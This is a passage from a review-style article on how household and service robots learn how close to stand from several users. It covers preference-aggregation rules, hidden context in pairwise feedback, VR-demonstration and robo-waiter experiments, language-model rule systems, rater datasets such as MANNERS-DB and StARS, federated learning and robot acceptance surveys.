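Raters can exaggerate too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates contain errors, the method resists lying only approximately. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a natural deterrent to lying, which is that people are worse off while they give misleading demonstrations. An owner who taught the robot to stop at 20 cm to lower the household average would have to put up with it at that distance while teaching.

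All of these rules ignore people's reasons. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier work on personalising robots assumed a single user, and propose a method that weighs arguments. Each argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, which rises with the strength of supporting arguments and falls with the strength of attacking ones. They demonstrate the method on a caregiver and a care recipient who want different things from a robot during a frailty assessment. With this method, the owner's poor hearing could count as a reason for a distance of 50 cm when the robot serves her, but not when it serves anyone else. But the result depends on the starting scores, and a guest who says nothing contributes no arguments.

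### When the robot does not know who answered

Several of the rules in the table require a record of who gave each answer. Many datasets do not include this, and a robot with a feedback button may not identify who pressed it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information hidden context. They and others study it mainly in chatbots, which learn from people's choices between two replies, but the mathematics also applies to choices between two distances.

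A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 80% of people slightly prefer a robot at 60 cm to one at 100 cm, and the other 20% cannot bear it at 60 cm. Average comfort may be higher at 100 cm, but 60 cm wins most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks options by how often each beats the others, which amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under that rule, too, people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

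No learning rule can always find the distance with the higher average comfort if it sees only which distance each person prefers. Suppose that in each of two households, half the people prefer 100 cm to 60 cm and half prefer the reverse. In the first household, those who prefer 100 cm gain 3 points of comfort at that distance and the others lose 1. In the second, those who prefer 100 cm gain 1 point and the others lose 3. Average comfort is therefore higher at 100 cm in the first household and at 60 cm in the second, but the learning rule gets the same evenly split answers from both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends this impossibility result to a wide range of assumptions about how people choose.

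They also show that the result can depend on which options people see. In one of their examples, raising a third option's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reversed the method's preference between the other two, although nobody's opinion had changed. Across 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys, they found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 306 and the winner in 136. A designer who chooses the distances for a comparison test can therefore influence which one wins without changing anyone's answers.

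An even split in people's answers may not mean that they disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three explanations. If everyone is answering inconsistently, the robot should average the answers. If half steadily prefer each option, it should learn separate settings. If nobody cares and the form forced them to pick, it should ask something else. Anonymous either/or answers look the same in all three cases, no matter how many answers there are.

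Two changes to the questions are enough to tell whether disagreement comes from real differences between people, inconsistency or indifference. The first is to ask the same person twice. If two people disagree half the time but neither contradicts their own earlier answer, the difference between them is real. The second is to offer a "no preference" button, which separates indifference from inconsistency. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a program given only anonymous answers did little better than chance at picking the right response, while one with both additions picked it reliably. They have not tested this on real people, who may remember and repeat their first answer.

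A robot can use repeated answers if it can tell that they came from the same person, even without a name. Shirali and colleagues find that linking answers in pairs is enough for an approximate correction towards the average preference. With feedback from every type of user, a program can learn the best average policy exactly. But if there are more than three types, any method that does so directly, without first modelling people's preferences, has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Those comparisons matter most for a household robot. Shirali and colleagues suggest learning a separate model for each type and then averaging the models.

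Rankings can sometimes separate different people's preferences even when the data don't show which answers came from the same person. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had 26 people, in pairs, rank video clips of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. Each ranking covered six clips, and the program had no record of which person in the pair had made it. Under their model of how people rank, six options per ranking are enough to separate two sets of preferences, and eight are enough for up to six sets, given enough rankings. In simulations with 100 pairs of artificial users, a program that modeled two sets of preferences improved over 15 rankings, but one that modeled a single set did not.

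The program has to know the number of sets in advance, or try several numbers. It also learns that different preferences exist, but not who holds them. In Naples, it might learn that one person wants 50 cm and another 120 cm, but it would still have to recognise who was in the chair, and a guest may not have agreed to be recognised.

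## Experiments with robots that learn from their users

In experiments, people have trained robots by fidgeting, frowning, talking and drawing paths on a virtual floor, but they have seldom named a distance. The designer's software has to translate these signals into changes in the robot's behaviour, so the designer influences how the robot behaves even when the user does all the teaching.

### Unspoken reactions

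Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a robot that learned from small body movements its human partner made without trying to teach it. The robot adjusted how far away it stood, how much it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. It used policy gradient learning, which tries slightly different settings, scores the person's reaction to each and shifts the settings towards the ones that scored better. If the robot stands 5 cm closer and looks away more often, and the person stops fidgeting, the program can't determine which change helped, so it needs several trials with different combinations.

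In the pilot study, the robot adapted to the individual preferences of twelve participants. Because the aim was to suit each person, the study does not show what the next person would have thought of the settings the robot had learned.

This kind of feedback helps the guest from Boston, who doesn't know that he can train the robot. When he pushes his chair back, the robot could treat that as a correction. But the designer still decides which movements count as discomfort, and a guest who only sits stiffly may teach the robot nothing. Akalin and Loutfi point out that social signals also change gradually, which affects how long the robot takes to learn. An owner is there every day, while a visitor may leave before the robot has learned much.

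A robot could also react to a visitor without storing anything. *Detecting Perceived Appropriateness of a Robot’s Social Positioning Behavior from Non-Verbal Cues* examines whether a robot can detect that it has come too close and correct itself during the same approach. The researchers had a robot repeatedly approach 30 people to deliver a spoken message, and varied both its distance and the background noise. Noise makes the cues harder to interpret, since someone who leans towards the robot may like it closer or may just be unable to hear it. This kind of correction would suit the guest well, because the robot wouldn't need to know who he was and the owner's 50 cm would stay unchanged. In 2025, *SensHRPS* similarly used eye-tracking to find out which features of a person's gaze reveal how comfortable they are with a tall humanoid robot.

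### Paths drawn in virtual reality

de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, let users show the robot what they wanted. Twenty-four people without expert knowledge put on a headset and saw a wheeled robot and its goal. They drew a path on the floor with a handheld controller and used its trigger to set the robot's speed. The robot drove the path at once, and the user could keep it or draw it again. Each person drew three to five paths for each of four positions in a corridor and four in a room. That makes 24 to 40 paths, and it took about 20 minutes.

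The program then trained a separate controller for each person in each of the two settings. Training each controller took 4 million simulated steps, equivalent to more than nine days of driving at five commands a second.

The reward function took away 5 points for a collision and 2.5 for running out of time. It did not include distance from the person, so the robot had to learn that from the paths users drew. One part of the program copied those paths while another looked for the highest reward. With an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, the robot would have taken the shortest path at top speed and passed very close to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues therefore awarded 5 points for reaching the goal only in the user's own demonstrations. They also gave copying twice the weight of reward-seeking for the first 350 of 800 rounds of training. Through these choices, the designers decided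 how much the users' paths should count against efficiency.

The controllers learned clear differences between users. One person had taught the robot to curve around smoothly and stay in view, and another had taught it to follow the wall at a greater distance. The robot kept to these styles even from starting points that nobody had demonstrated. But when a user's paths favored neither side, the controller usually settled on one. A visitor could easily mistake this untaught behavior for a local custom.

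In the demonstrations, the robot's closest distance to the person averaged 1.1 m, with a spread of 0.2 m. If that spread reflects differences between users, and their distances follow a bell curve, a fixed setting of 1.1 m would have been within 0.2 m of the distance that about two thirds of them wanted. The path's shape varied a lot from person to person, so individual training may have mattered more for the route than for the distance.

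The same people came back for a second session in virtual reality and compared three controllers without being told which was which: a plain obstacle avoider, one that used a designer's social cost function, and the one they had trained. They found their own more comfortable and less unpleasantly close, and they preferred it, all by clear margins. But they always tried it last, and de Heuvel and colleagues accept that the order may have affected the ratings. Participants then met a real robot running their controller and gave it 4.5 out of 5 for comfort and 4.3 for reflecting their preferences. The system can account for only one person near the robot.

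In a follow-up, *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022), the user can walk around while the robot drives, then watch a replay from outside. The researchers recorded the demonstrations themselves, so the "personal" preferences the robot learned were those of its designers.

### A waiter trained by a crowd and then by its customers

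McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes (2022), in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, trained a humanoid waiter in two stages. First, people recruited online labelled examples of how the robot might position itself and move as it approached someone. The team used reinforcement learning to train the waiter's starting policy on those labels.

In the second stage, 21 people played customers. Each met four versions of the robot waiter, with four tasks per version. One version behaved at random, one kept to the starting policy, one adapted to what the customer said and one adapted to the customer's facial expression. McQuillin and colleagues recorded speech and faces with all four versions.

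Customers rated both adaptive waiters as more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and thought the adaptive ones positioned themselves more appropriately. They liked the speech-adaptive version best, and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they had said. Gunes and Churamani conclude from this that a robot with a task to do needs explicit feedback about the task as well as facial expressions. A frown may mean that the waiter is too close or that it brought the wrong drink, and it is unclear which unless the customer says so.

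The evidence against using facial expressions as feedback is weaker for distance than for the task as a whole. Positioning improved with both facial and spoken feedback, and a question about adapting to what the customer said naturally favours the version that used speech. Facial expressions also have an advantage over speech, because the robot can keep reading them when people tire of giving feedback. Gunes and Churamani suggest that combining the two could work better still, but the experiment did not test the combination.

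The adaptive waiter follows the norms of two groups. The online raters determined its starting behaviour, and each customer changed only the behaviours he or she reacted to. Suppose the raters favoured a distance of 120 cm, a customer wants 60 cm, and each reaction moves the robot a fifth of the remaining way. After four reactions it stands about 85 cm away, with 41% of the original gap left. If the customer never reacts to how the robot approaches from behind, it will keep doing so the way the raters preferred.

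In a real café, the waiter would either keep or forget what it learned from each customer after they left. If it forgot, it would serve the next customer by the raters' norms, whereas remembering would mix in the norms of everyone served earlier that day. Participants rated the waiter while it was adapting to them, so the results don't show which policy is better.

A robot that settles on one person's preferences doesn't always please even that person. Gunes and Churamani describe an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles with a robot tutor. They preferred a tutor that varied its encouragement to one that had converged on a particular style for them, and they solved the puzzles more efficiently with the varied tutor. In another experiment, though, 20 people clearly preferred a wellbeing coach that kept adapting to them. Neither experiment tested how much distance a robot should keep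 from people, where variety is probably less welcome.

### Spoken preferences turned into rules

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method for turning requests in ordinary language into robot behaviour. A vision model looks at a camera image and describes the scene in a fixed format. A language model turns the user's request into a rule, such as keeping farther from people in the kitchen, and stores it in plain words with an explanation. A second language model compares the stored rules with the current scene description and sets four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people and speed. The driving program has already learned to handle different mixtures of these weights, so a new request needs no retraining.

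The researchers chose the fields on the form. The room is a kitchen, living room, dining room or bedroom, with an open description if none of these fits. The light is bright, gentle or low, and people are present or absent. The listed options give 24 combinations, none of which distinguishes the owner from a guest. The form also has a short summary of the scene, which might mention an elderly woman on the sofa, but nothing in the system identifies her as the owner's mother.

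The team tried the system on a Toyota robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket. The table compares drives with no preference to drives after a request to stay as far from people as possible. Each figure is an average over five runs. Distances are also averaged over each drive, so the robot was sometimes closer to people than the table shows.

| Place | Distance, no request | Distance, "stay far away" | Speed, no request | Speed, "stay far away" |
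|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 m | 1.25 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Home kitchen | 1.42 m | 2.01 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Supermarket | 0.94 m | 1.23 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

When asked to keep its distance, the robot stayed 24 to 59 cm farther away, but it also slowed down, and in the kitchen it moved at less than half its usual speed. A person who asks for more room may not want to wait longer for the robot to get past. In the kitchen, asking for the shortest route raised the average distance to 1.94 m, almost as much as asking for distance did. Something other than the request for distance may therefore have caused the increase there.

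People took part mainly in a separate study, in which twenty-four participants looked at photographs of rooms and stated preferences about route, distance and speed, the topics the researchers had asked about. They then rated how easy it was to interpret the rules that two language models had written from their requests, giving averages of 6.35 and 6.08 on a seven-point scale. The robot did not act on any of these requests during the study, so the scores show that people felt understood, but not that they would have liked the resulting behaviour. The accuracy test was also limited, because it compared the models' output with answers the researchers had written themselves. The best model was off by 0.10 on average. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't apply a rule about guests without information about who is a guest.

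If a new request contradicts an old rule, the system deletes the old rule. In Naples, a guest's request that the robot keep back in the living room would erase the owner's request that it come close. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge the problem of conflicting requests and suggest that the robot should ask before it changes the rules. Because the rules are in plain words, the owner could read what had changed and change it back, which is much harder with a controller trained on drawn paths.

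The system is also slow to respond when someone comes in. On the robot, reading the scene took about 9.6 seconds and setting the four numbers took another 3.3. At its normal speed in the kitchen, the robot would travel about 3 m before a rule about people took effect, although the driving program would still avoid a collision.

### A robot with four style settings

*SoGuDiff*, released in September 2026, replaces the spoken request with four settings, each ranging from −1 to +1. They control how much room the robot leaves, which side it passes on, how readily it gives way and how strongly it avoids cutting through groups. Whoever deploys the robot can change them without retraining it. The designers drew the four settings from earlier research on how people and robots move.

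A planning program, not a user, generated the demonstrations that trained this robot, using distances from Hall's zones. At the lowest setting for room, the program kept people outside a radius of about 0.5 m. The radius is about 1.2 m at the middle setting and 3.7 m at the highest. It rises in equal ratios within each half of the scale, so a setting of +0.5 would correspond to about 2.1 m. An operator in Riyadh or Nagasaki can choose any point on the scale, but the three distances that define it come from the middle-class Americans Hall studied.

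In simulation, raising this setting from −1 to +1 increased the average distance to the nearest pedestrian from 2.27 to 3.28 m. The neutral setting gave 2.38 m, so nearly all of the increase came between neutral and +1. Someone who wanted the robot closer could bring it only 11 cm nearer on average by turning the setting from neutral to −1. The robot would then spend 2.4% of the time on course to hit someone within 1.5 seconds, up from 0.4%.

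The settings also affect one another. At neutral, the robot cut between people walking together 18% of the time. With the distance setting at its maximum, it stopped doing so and passed more often on the right. When the designers turned all four settings to −1, the robot's preference for the left was a little over half as strong as when they changed only the passing-side setting.

One setting per building makes sense for the side on which the robot passes people, but less so for the distance it keeps from them. The robot applies a single distance setting to everyone in the scene, so it would treat the owner and her guest the same even if it could tell them apart. The simulated pedestrians ignored the robot. The tests on a real robot showed that the styles look different, for example in passing left or right, but did not measure which style people prefer.

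The choice of settings matters too, because users can't adjust behaviour that no setting controls. *Look Further* found that people's impressions of a delivery robot improved when it moved from the middle of a hallway to the side while they were still eight metres away. None of the four numbers in Sethuraman and colleagues' system controls how early the robot reacts. *SoGuDiff* comes closer, with a setting for giving way that covers up to about 2.8 seconds ahead in the demonstrations. But a person walking at normal speed and a robot approaching at 1 m/s would close an eight-metre gap in about 3.4 seconds, so even at the top setting the robot would probably start to move over later than *Look Further* recommends.

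### When the trainer is also the judge

The users in de Heuvel and colleagues' study liked the controllers they had trained. To see how little that implies about anyone else, let *i* be the person who trained a controller and *j* the person who rates it. The rating can be split into three parts:

*Rᵢⱼ* = *qᵢ* + *gⱼ* + *mᵢⱼ*

Here *qᵢ* is how good the controller is for people in general, *gⱼ* is how generous the rater is, and *mᵢⱼ* is how well this controller suits this rater. Twenty-four users and 24 controllers make 576 possible pairs for each room, but the study covered only the 24 in which trainer and rater were the same person. Having the same people rate two standard planners corrects for generosity but does not separate general quality from personal fit.

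The trained controllers may all have been better for people in general, because they turned aside earlier and kept about a metre away. In that case, a guest would probably like the owner's controller too. Or each controller may have suited only its trainer, and a guest might be better off with a standard planner. People who have spent 20 minutes teaching a robot may also be inclined to approve of the result, which would raise the scores even if the training benefited neither the trainer nor a guest.

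A fairly cheap experiment would distinguish between these explanations. Each participant would rate their own controller and a few trained by strangers, without knowing whose was whose. If their own scored 4.5 and the strangers' scored 4.4, one good controller could serve everybody. If the strangers' scored only 3, the robot would need to recognise each person so that it could use the controller they had trained.

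Running the same experiment in two cities could distinguish norms from preferences. People in Naples and Boston would each rate their own controller, some from other people in their city, and some from the other city. If they rated their neighbours' controllers lower than their own, the difference would measure personal preference. Still lower ratings for controllers from the other city would be evidence of a difference between the groups, though the cause could be something other than norms, such as experience with robots.

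When a trainer judges how the robot treats other people, the judgment depends partly on where the trainer stands. In *Point of View* (2026), participants rated identical robot paths as seen by the person nearest the robot, by someone farther away and from overhead. Their ratings of how sociable and how disturbing the robot was differed significantly between the three views. A path that caused high discomfort from the nearest position could look perfectly comfortable from the farther one. The owner in Naples could watch from across the room as the robot served her guest, see nothing wrong and praise it for stopping at a distance he disliked.

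## Rating data and models that keep raters apart

A robot can also learn social norms from people who have never met it. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) presents MANNERS-DB, a dataset built from 750 computer-generated pictures of a living room. A program placed adults, children, animals and a humanoid robot around the room, and a circle or an arrow showed where the robot was about to act. For each picture, about 15 people hired through a crowdsourcing platform scored eight actions, such as vacuuming, carrying drinks or starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and explained their scores in a sentence or two. As an attention check, they also had to report whether the picture contained a child or an animal.

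Most actions scored higher the farther the robot was from the nearest person. But starting a conversation scored highest inside Hall's intimate zone, and its score fell steadily with distance. Tjomsland and colleagues had expected the score to peak in the personal zone, where friends talk. Perhaps raters looking at a picture don't feel crowded by a robot standing next to someone else.

### What an average leaves out

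A learning program usually gets only the average score for each picture. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) still average the scores of about three people for each picture and treat the result as the correct answer.

Suppose half the raters share the tastes of the owner in Naples and half share those of her guest from Boston. They score a robot that brings tea and stops at one of three distances.

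| Distance | Score from the owner's half | Score from the guest's half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 85 cm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 120 cm | 1 | 5 | 3 |

No rater gave the average score at either 50 or 120 cm. A program trained only on the averages learns that distance makes no difference, though every rater thinks it matters a great deal.

Raters of MANNERS-DB disagreed a lot. Tjomsland and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the pictures rather than from who scored them. For carrying drinks within the circle, it was 0.048 for a single person's score and 0.378 for the average of everyone who scored the picture. For vacuuming, it was 0.317 and 0.848. The figures for averages are higher because individual differences partly cancel out. They mean that another panel from the same pool would produce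 similar averages, not that individual raters agreed.

Less cancels out in a small panel. If the agreement for single scores is *ρ*, the agreement for an average of *k* scores is

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With three raters, this gives 0.58 for vacuuming and 0.13 for carrying drinks, if the people who rated Karpinski and colleagues' pictures agreed about as much as those who rated MANNERS-DB. The score treated as correct for carrying drinks would then depend mostly on which three people rated the picture.

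### Who the raters were

In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) predict each rater's own scores instead of the average. This requires datasets that record who gave each score, and they used two of nearly equal size. One of them, MannersDB+, expands MANNERS-DB to 3,000 pictures, and each rating in it is one person's scores for all nine actions in a picture.

| | MannersDB+ | SocNav1 |
|---|---|---|
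| Ratings | 9,238 | 9,280 |
| Raters | 444 | 12 |
| Ratings per rater | about 21 | about 773 |
| Ratings per scene | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| What people scored | nine household actions | how much a robot disturbs people |
| Where raters lived | not stated | Spain |
| Who they were | not stated | three project researchers, nine computer science students |

Ozbey and colleagues do not say where the 444 people lived or how they were recruited. Tjomsland and colleagues describe the raters of the original dataset only as "a varied group of English speakers", who could live in Britain, Nigeria or the Philippines. A designer who trains a robot on these scores can't tell whose norms it has learned. Several later systems from the same Cambridge laboratory use these pictures, so they have the same problem.

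The raters of SocNav1 are better documented but much more alike. Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2019) describe them in *SocNav1* as native middle-class residents of Spain aged 22 to 45, about 30% of them women. They gave 773 ratings each on average, but three people supplied 5,522 ratings, or 60% of the total. The dataset's successor, which adds movement, had even fewer raters, with six people scoring all 13,406 samples for *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021).

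SocNav1's designers also influenced the scores. Raters saw a room from above, with the robot in the centre, and gave a score on a slider from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect). Manso and colleagues encouraged them to go by how they thought they would feel, but also told them in written guidelines that a robot disturbs people more the closer it is, and that smaller distances are more acceptable in small, crowded rooms. A rater who finds it cold or rude when others keep their distance, as Hall's Arab diplomat did, would have had to ignore the guidelines to express that.

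This may be partly why the raters agreed so well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the three people Manso and colleagues compared was 0.61 to 0.71. When each of them scored the same scenes again, their agreement with their own earlier answers was not much higher, at 0.76 to 0.84.

### How StARS represents a rater

StARS adapts a method that websites use to recommend films. It represents each rater, scene and action as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the scores.

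Training starts by rescaling the scores for each action so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A neural network called the scene encoder then learns to turn a description of the scene, such as how many people there are and how far away they are, into a vector that helps predict anyone's scores. Finally, the program gives each rater, scene and action a vector of random numbers and adjusts all of them, along with the encoder, to reduce the prediction error. The predicted score is

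*ŷ* = (**p** ⊙ (**q** + **h**) + **h**) · **r** + *b*(rater) + *b*(scene) + *b*

Here **p** is the rater's vector, **q** is a vector for that scene, **h** is the encoder's output and **r** is the action's vector. ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot does the same and then adds up the results. The program adjusts the scene to the rater's tastes, adds the general view of the scene and checks how well the total fits the action. The three offsets allow for generous raters, scenes where everything scores well and the overall level of the scores.

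Suppose each list has only one number. Let **h** be 1 when the robot is very near someone, and let **r** be −0.5 for carrying drinks, because raters generally dislike having it so near. With **q** and the offsets at zero, the prediction is (*p* + 1) × (−0.5). For someone with *p* = 0, this is −0.5, half a standard deviation below the action's average score. The owner in Naples might have *p* = −2, which gives +0.5, and her guest *p* = 1, which gives −1. In practice the lists are longer, and their entries don't have such plain meanings.

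On MannersDB+, the best model's correlation with individual scores was 0.31 when it used only the scene and 0.57 with StARS. Its typical error fell from 1.26 to 1.09 points on the five-point scale. The gain on SocNav1 was small because its raters differed too little for StARS to learn much about them. The best correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.94, and the typical error fell from about 13 to 11 points out of 100.

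Some of the gain on MannersDB+ may be unrelated to norms. Each rater's offset improves the predictions by accounting for how generous or strict that rater is, but it hardly affects which action the robot should choose, because it moves all of that rater's scores in the same direction. The terms for each scene also let the program use other raters' ratings of the same scene. Ozbey and colleagues compare the full system only with models that have none of these parts, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

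### What a newcomer gets

The guest from Boston has rated nothing. If the designer sets his vector and offset to zero, the formula shrinks to

*ŷ* = **h** · **r** + *b*(scene) + *b*

The owner's flat isn't in the dataset either, so the scene's offset is also zero, which leaves **h** · **r** + *b*. The existing raters' scores determined all of these numbers, and converting the result back to the five-point scale adds the average score those raters gave the action. The guest therefore gets a prediction based on the norms of 444 people, who may not include anyone like him. With SocNav1, he would get the norms of 12 people, three of whom count for more than the other nine together.

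The prediction for a newcomer may also differ from the one for the average rater. Suppose the learned values of *p* in the one-number case average 0.4. For a robot that comes very near, the model would then predict −0.7 for an average rater but −0.5 for a newcomer, so the robot would be a little too willing to approach strangers. The designer could avoid this by starting newcomers at the average vector. Leaving a newcomer's vector at its random starting value would be worse, because it would give the newcomer arbitrary tastes.

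Ozbey and colleagues tested their system on a random fifth of the ratings, rather than holding out a fifth of the raters. Someone with 21 ratings would have about 17 of them in the training data, so the program had already been trained on ratings from practically everyone in the test. It had usually been trained on ratings of the same picture as well. If three people rated a picture and one of those ratings is in the test, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data. The test therefore differs from a new home, where a robot would have no earlier ratings from the people or of the rooms.

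A better test would leave 44 of the raters out of training, then give the program none, one, five or ten ratings from each before it predicted their scores for unfamiliar pictures. It might not need many ratings, because when Ozbey and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of the data, accuracy improved fastest with the first ratings added. They suggest that a robot at work could learn a person's vector from corrections and interruptions.

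### Explanations where people disagree

A newcomer could also tell the robot why he wants something. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses people's explanations in scenes where raters tend to disagree. It sorts scenes into "certain" and "uncertain" by how much raters' scores varied. When a scene is certain, the robot uses the scores a language model gives each action. When it is uncertain, another network corrects those scores using the person's explanation, for example that a child is next to the robot.

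With GPT-4o as the language model, using the explanations raised the correlation between the network's corrected scores and people's scores from 0.47 to 0.57. Doğan and colleagues put all the ratings of a picture in either the training set or the test set, so the predictions were for new scenes. The system needs no earlier ratings from the person, which would suit a first-time guest who is willing to give explanations.

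However, the robot has to detect that people might disagree before it asks. On MannersDB+, the best classifier distinguished disputed scenes from settled ones with an average accuracy of 56%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for people. When the robot mistakes a disputed scene for a settled one, it uses the language model's answer, and a minority view has no effect.

Three raters are too few to reveal a minority, which is part of the difficulty. If one person in five objects to an action, a panel of three will include no objector 51% of the time, and the scene may look uncontroversial. With 15 raters, this happens about 4% of the time. The classifiers did better on the original MANNERS-DB, which has nearly 15 ratings per scene, but the best reached only 64%.

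The system can also miss the reason for a minority view. One evaluator read 100 randomly chosen explanations and sorted them into nine categories. Doğan and colleagues later dropped two of these, including noise, because too few explanations mentioned them. The other seven cover safety, the robot's abilities, the size of its working area, which way it faces, how close it is, whether people are busy and how crowded the room is. If the owner in Naples said she needed the robot nearer because she was hard of hearing, the system could record that it was too far away, but not why. The comparison that gave 0.57 left out ratings whose explanations fitted none of the categories, so it doesn't show how the system treats people with unusual reasons.

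### Sharing what robots learn across homes

Robots in different homes could learn from one another's users without pooling recordings of them. Checker, Churamani and Gunes (2024), in *Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments*, explain the basic method, federated averaging. Each robot trains its own copy of a model on what happens in its home and sends the model's weights to a server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back to every robot. In federated continual learning, the robots must also learn from a sequence of new situations without forgetting what they learned from earlier ones.

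Averaging different users' models can harm people with unusual preferences. In *Federated Continual Learning for Socially Aware Robotics*, Guerdan and Gunes (2022) cite earlier findings that it made results worse for some users, an effect called "negative transfer". Their own method penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier users or for users of other robots. This helps a robot remember what it learned, but it could also make it harder for later users to change the norms the robot learned from the first ones.

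*Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (Churamani, Checker and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which robots share only part of their model. Each robot sends the server the layers that extract features from a picture, and keeps in the home the layers that turn those features into scores. A household with unusual norms could then use what other robots have learned about recognising people and furniture, without other households changing what its own robot rates as too close.

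The experiments do not test whether this works, because the simulated homes had different pictures but the same norms. Churamani and colleagues divided the training pictures from MANNERS-DB among two or ten homes and tested every home on the same set of pictures. The scores were averages, so any minority view was lost before training began. With ten homes and no artificially altered copies of the pictures, federated averaging reached a correlation of 0.49 when the robots shared the whole model and 0.46 when they kept the scoring layers at home. Sharing the whole model should work best when all homes have the same norms, but the result could reverse if their norms differed.

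MannersDB+ records who gave each score, so researchers could use its existing data to run a more useful experiment. They could assign each simulated home a few raters with similar tastes, choose raters with unusual tastes for one home, and test each robot on how well it predicts its own raters' scores for pictures left out of training. This would show how much accuracy a minority household loses when its robot shares all, part or none of its model with the other homes' robots.

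It is also unclear how well the method works in new places. The full version, which generates artificial examples of earlier situations to train on, performed best in Churamani and colleagues' comparison. But when Karpinski and colleagues adapted it to learn about a home and five office spaces in turn, it performed worst of all the methods they tried, with a correlation of −0.05, compared with 0.55 for their own method.

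Keeping the scoring layers at home stops neighbours' feedback from overriding a household's norms, but it doesn't protect a minority within the household. In Naples, the owner, her sister and the guest would share one set of layers, which would learn mostly from whoever gave the most feedback. The robot could add a vector for each person, as StARS does, but the guest's vector would still start at the default.

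## Evidence on people who share the space but never trained the robot

Most models of technology acceptance are meant to predict whether someone will use a product, so they are little help with the guest from Boston, who has no plans to use the robot. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models*, Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure called existence acceptance for people like him. It is a person's passive approval of a robot's presence in a space they share. Someone can approve of a robot's presence and still dislike how close it comes, so a designer needs to know about both.

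### Approval of a pictured robot in Germany and Japan

In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese online. Participants saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and a metre tall, read a description of meeting it, and rated on a seven-point scale whether they would accept such robots in their city. The Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44 (*p* = .045).

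That is weak evidence of a difference in acceptance, because it was one of 21 comparisons between the countries. If the countries did not differ, 21 comparisons would produce about one result below .05 on average. The gap is also small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen German participant is more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese participant 56% of the time. The Japanese participants feared the robot more (2.77 against 2.21), and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

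Zeng and colleagues also estimated what makes people accept the robot. Perceived social norms had the same direct effect on acceptance in Japan and Germany (0.24). These norms concern attitudes to robots in public, not how a robot should behave, so the result suggests that people accept robots partly because they think others do. Trust (0.31) and fear (−0.25) had direct effects only in Japan, while usefulness, interest and anger had direct effects only in Germany. But when indirect effects were included, trust and social norms had the largest positive effects in both countries.

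The researchers inferred causes from patterns in answers that people gave in a single sitting, and they specified in advance that acceptance came last in the causal order. An experiment that changed how much people trusted the robot would provide stronger evidence.

People looking at a picture also don't experience a robot blocking a doorway or coming up behind them. The survey used a single question to measure approval of a type of robot somewhere in the city, so it doesn't show how much room people want from the robot. Someone who answered 6 might answer 3 after stepping around the robot every morning for a month.

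### Meeting robots in airports and hallways

*Walking with Robots* studies two commercial cleaning robots filmed for six hours at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped in front of a mother and child, who waited and then walked around it. The robot started again in the same direction, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past. In another, people queuing at a café moved apart to let a robot through, but it hesitated and then went around them. A couple waiting outside a toilet had to snatch their bags out of a robot's path.

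The robots mostly avoided collisions, partly because passengers moved. The people who ran the robots considered them a success, and a program that counted only collisions and complaints would have learned that the robots' behaviour was fine. The researchers chose clips that showed problems clearly, so the clips don't show how often these problems occur.

*Look Further* reports a study in which 42 employees of the company developing a delivery robot met the robot in a mock-up of a residential hallway in Japan. They rated the robot that moved aside eight metres ahead at 5.15 out of 7 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, both significantly higher than for robots that kept going, slowed down or stopped when they came near. It also seemed more polite than the robots that kept going or slowed down, but not significantly more polite than the one that stopped.

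Moving early may not explain the whole improvement. The robot that moved aside also drove 20 cm closer to the wall than the others, which left people more room. A fairer comparison would have kept all the robots the same distance from the wall.

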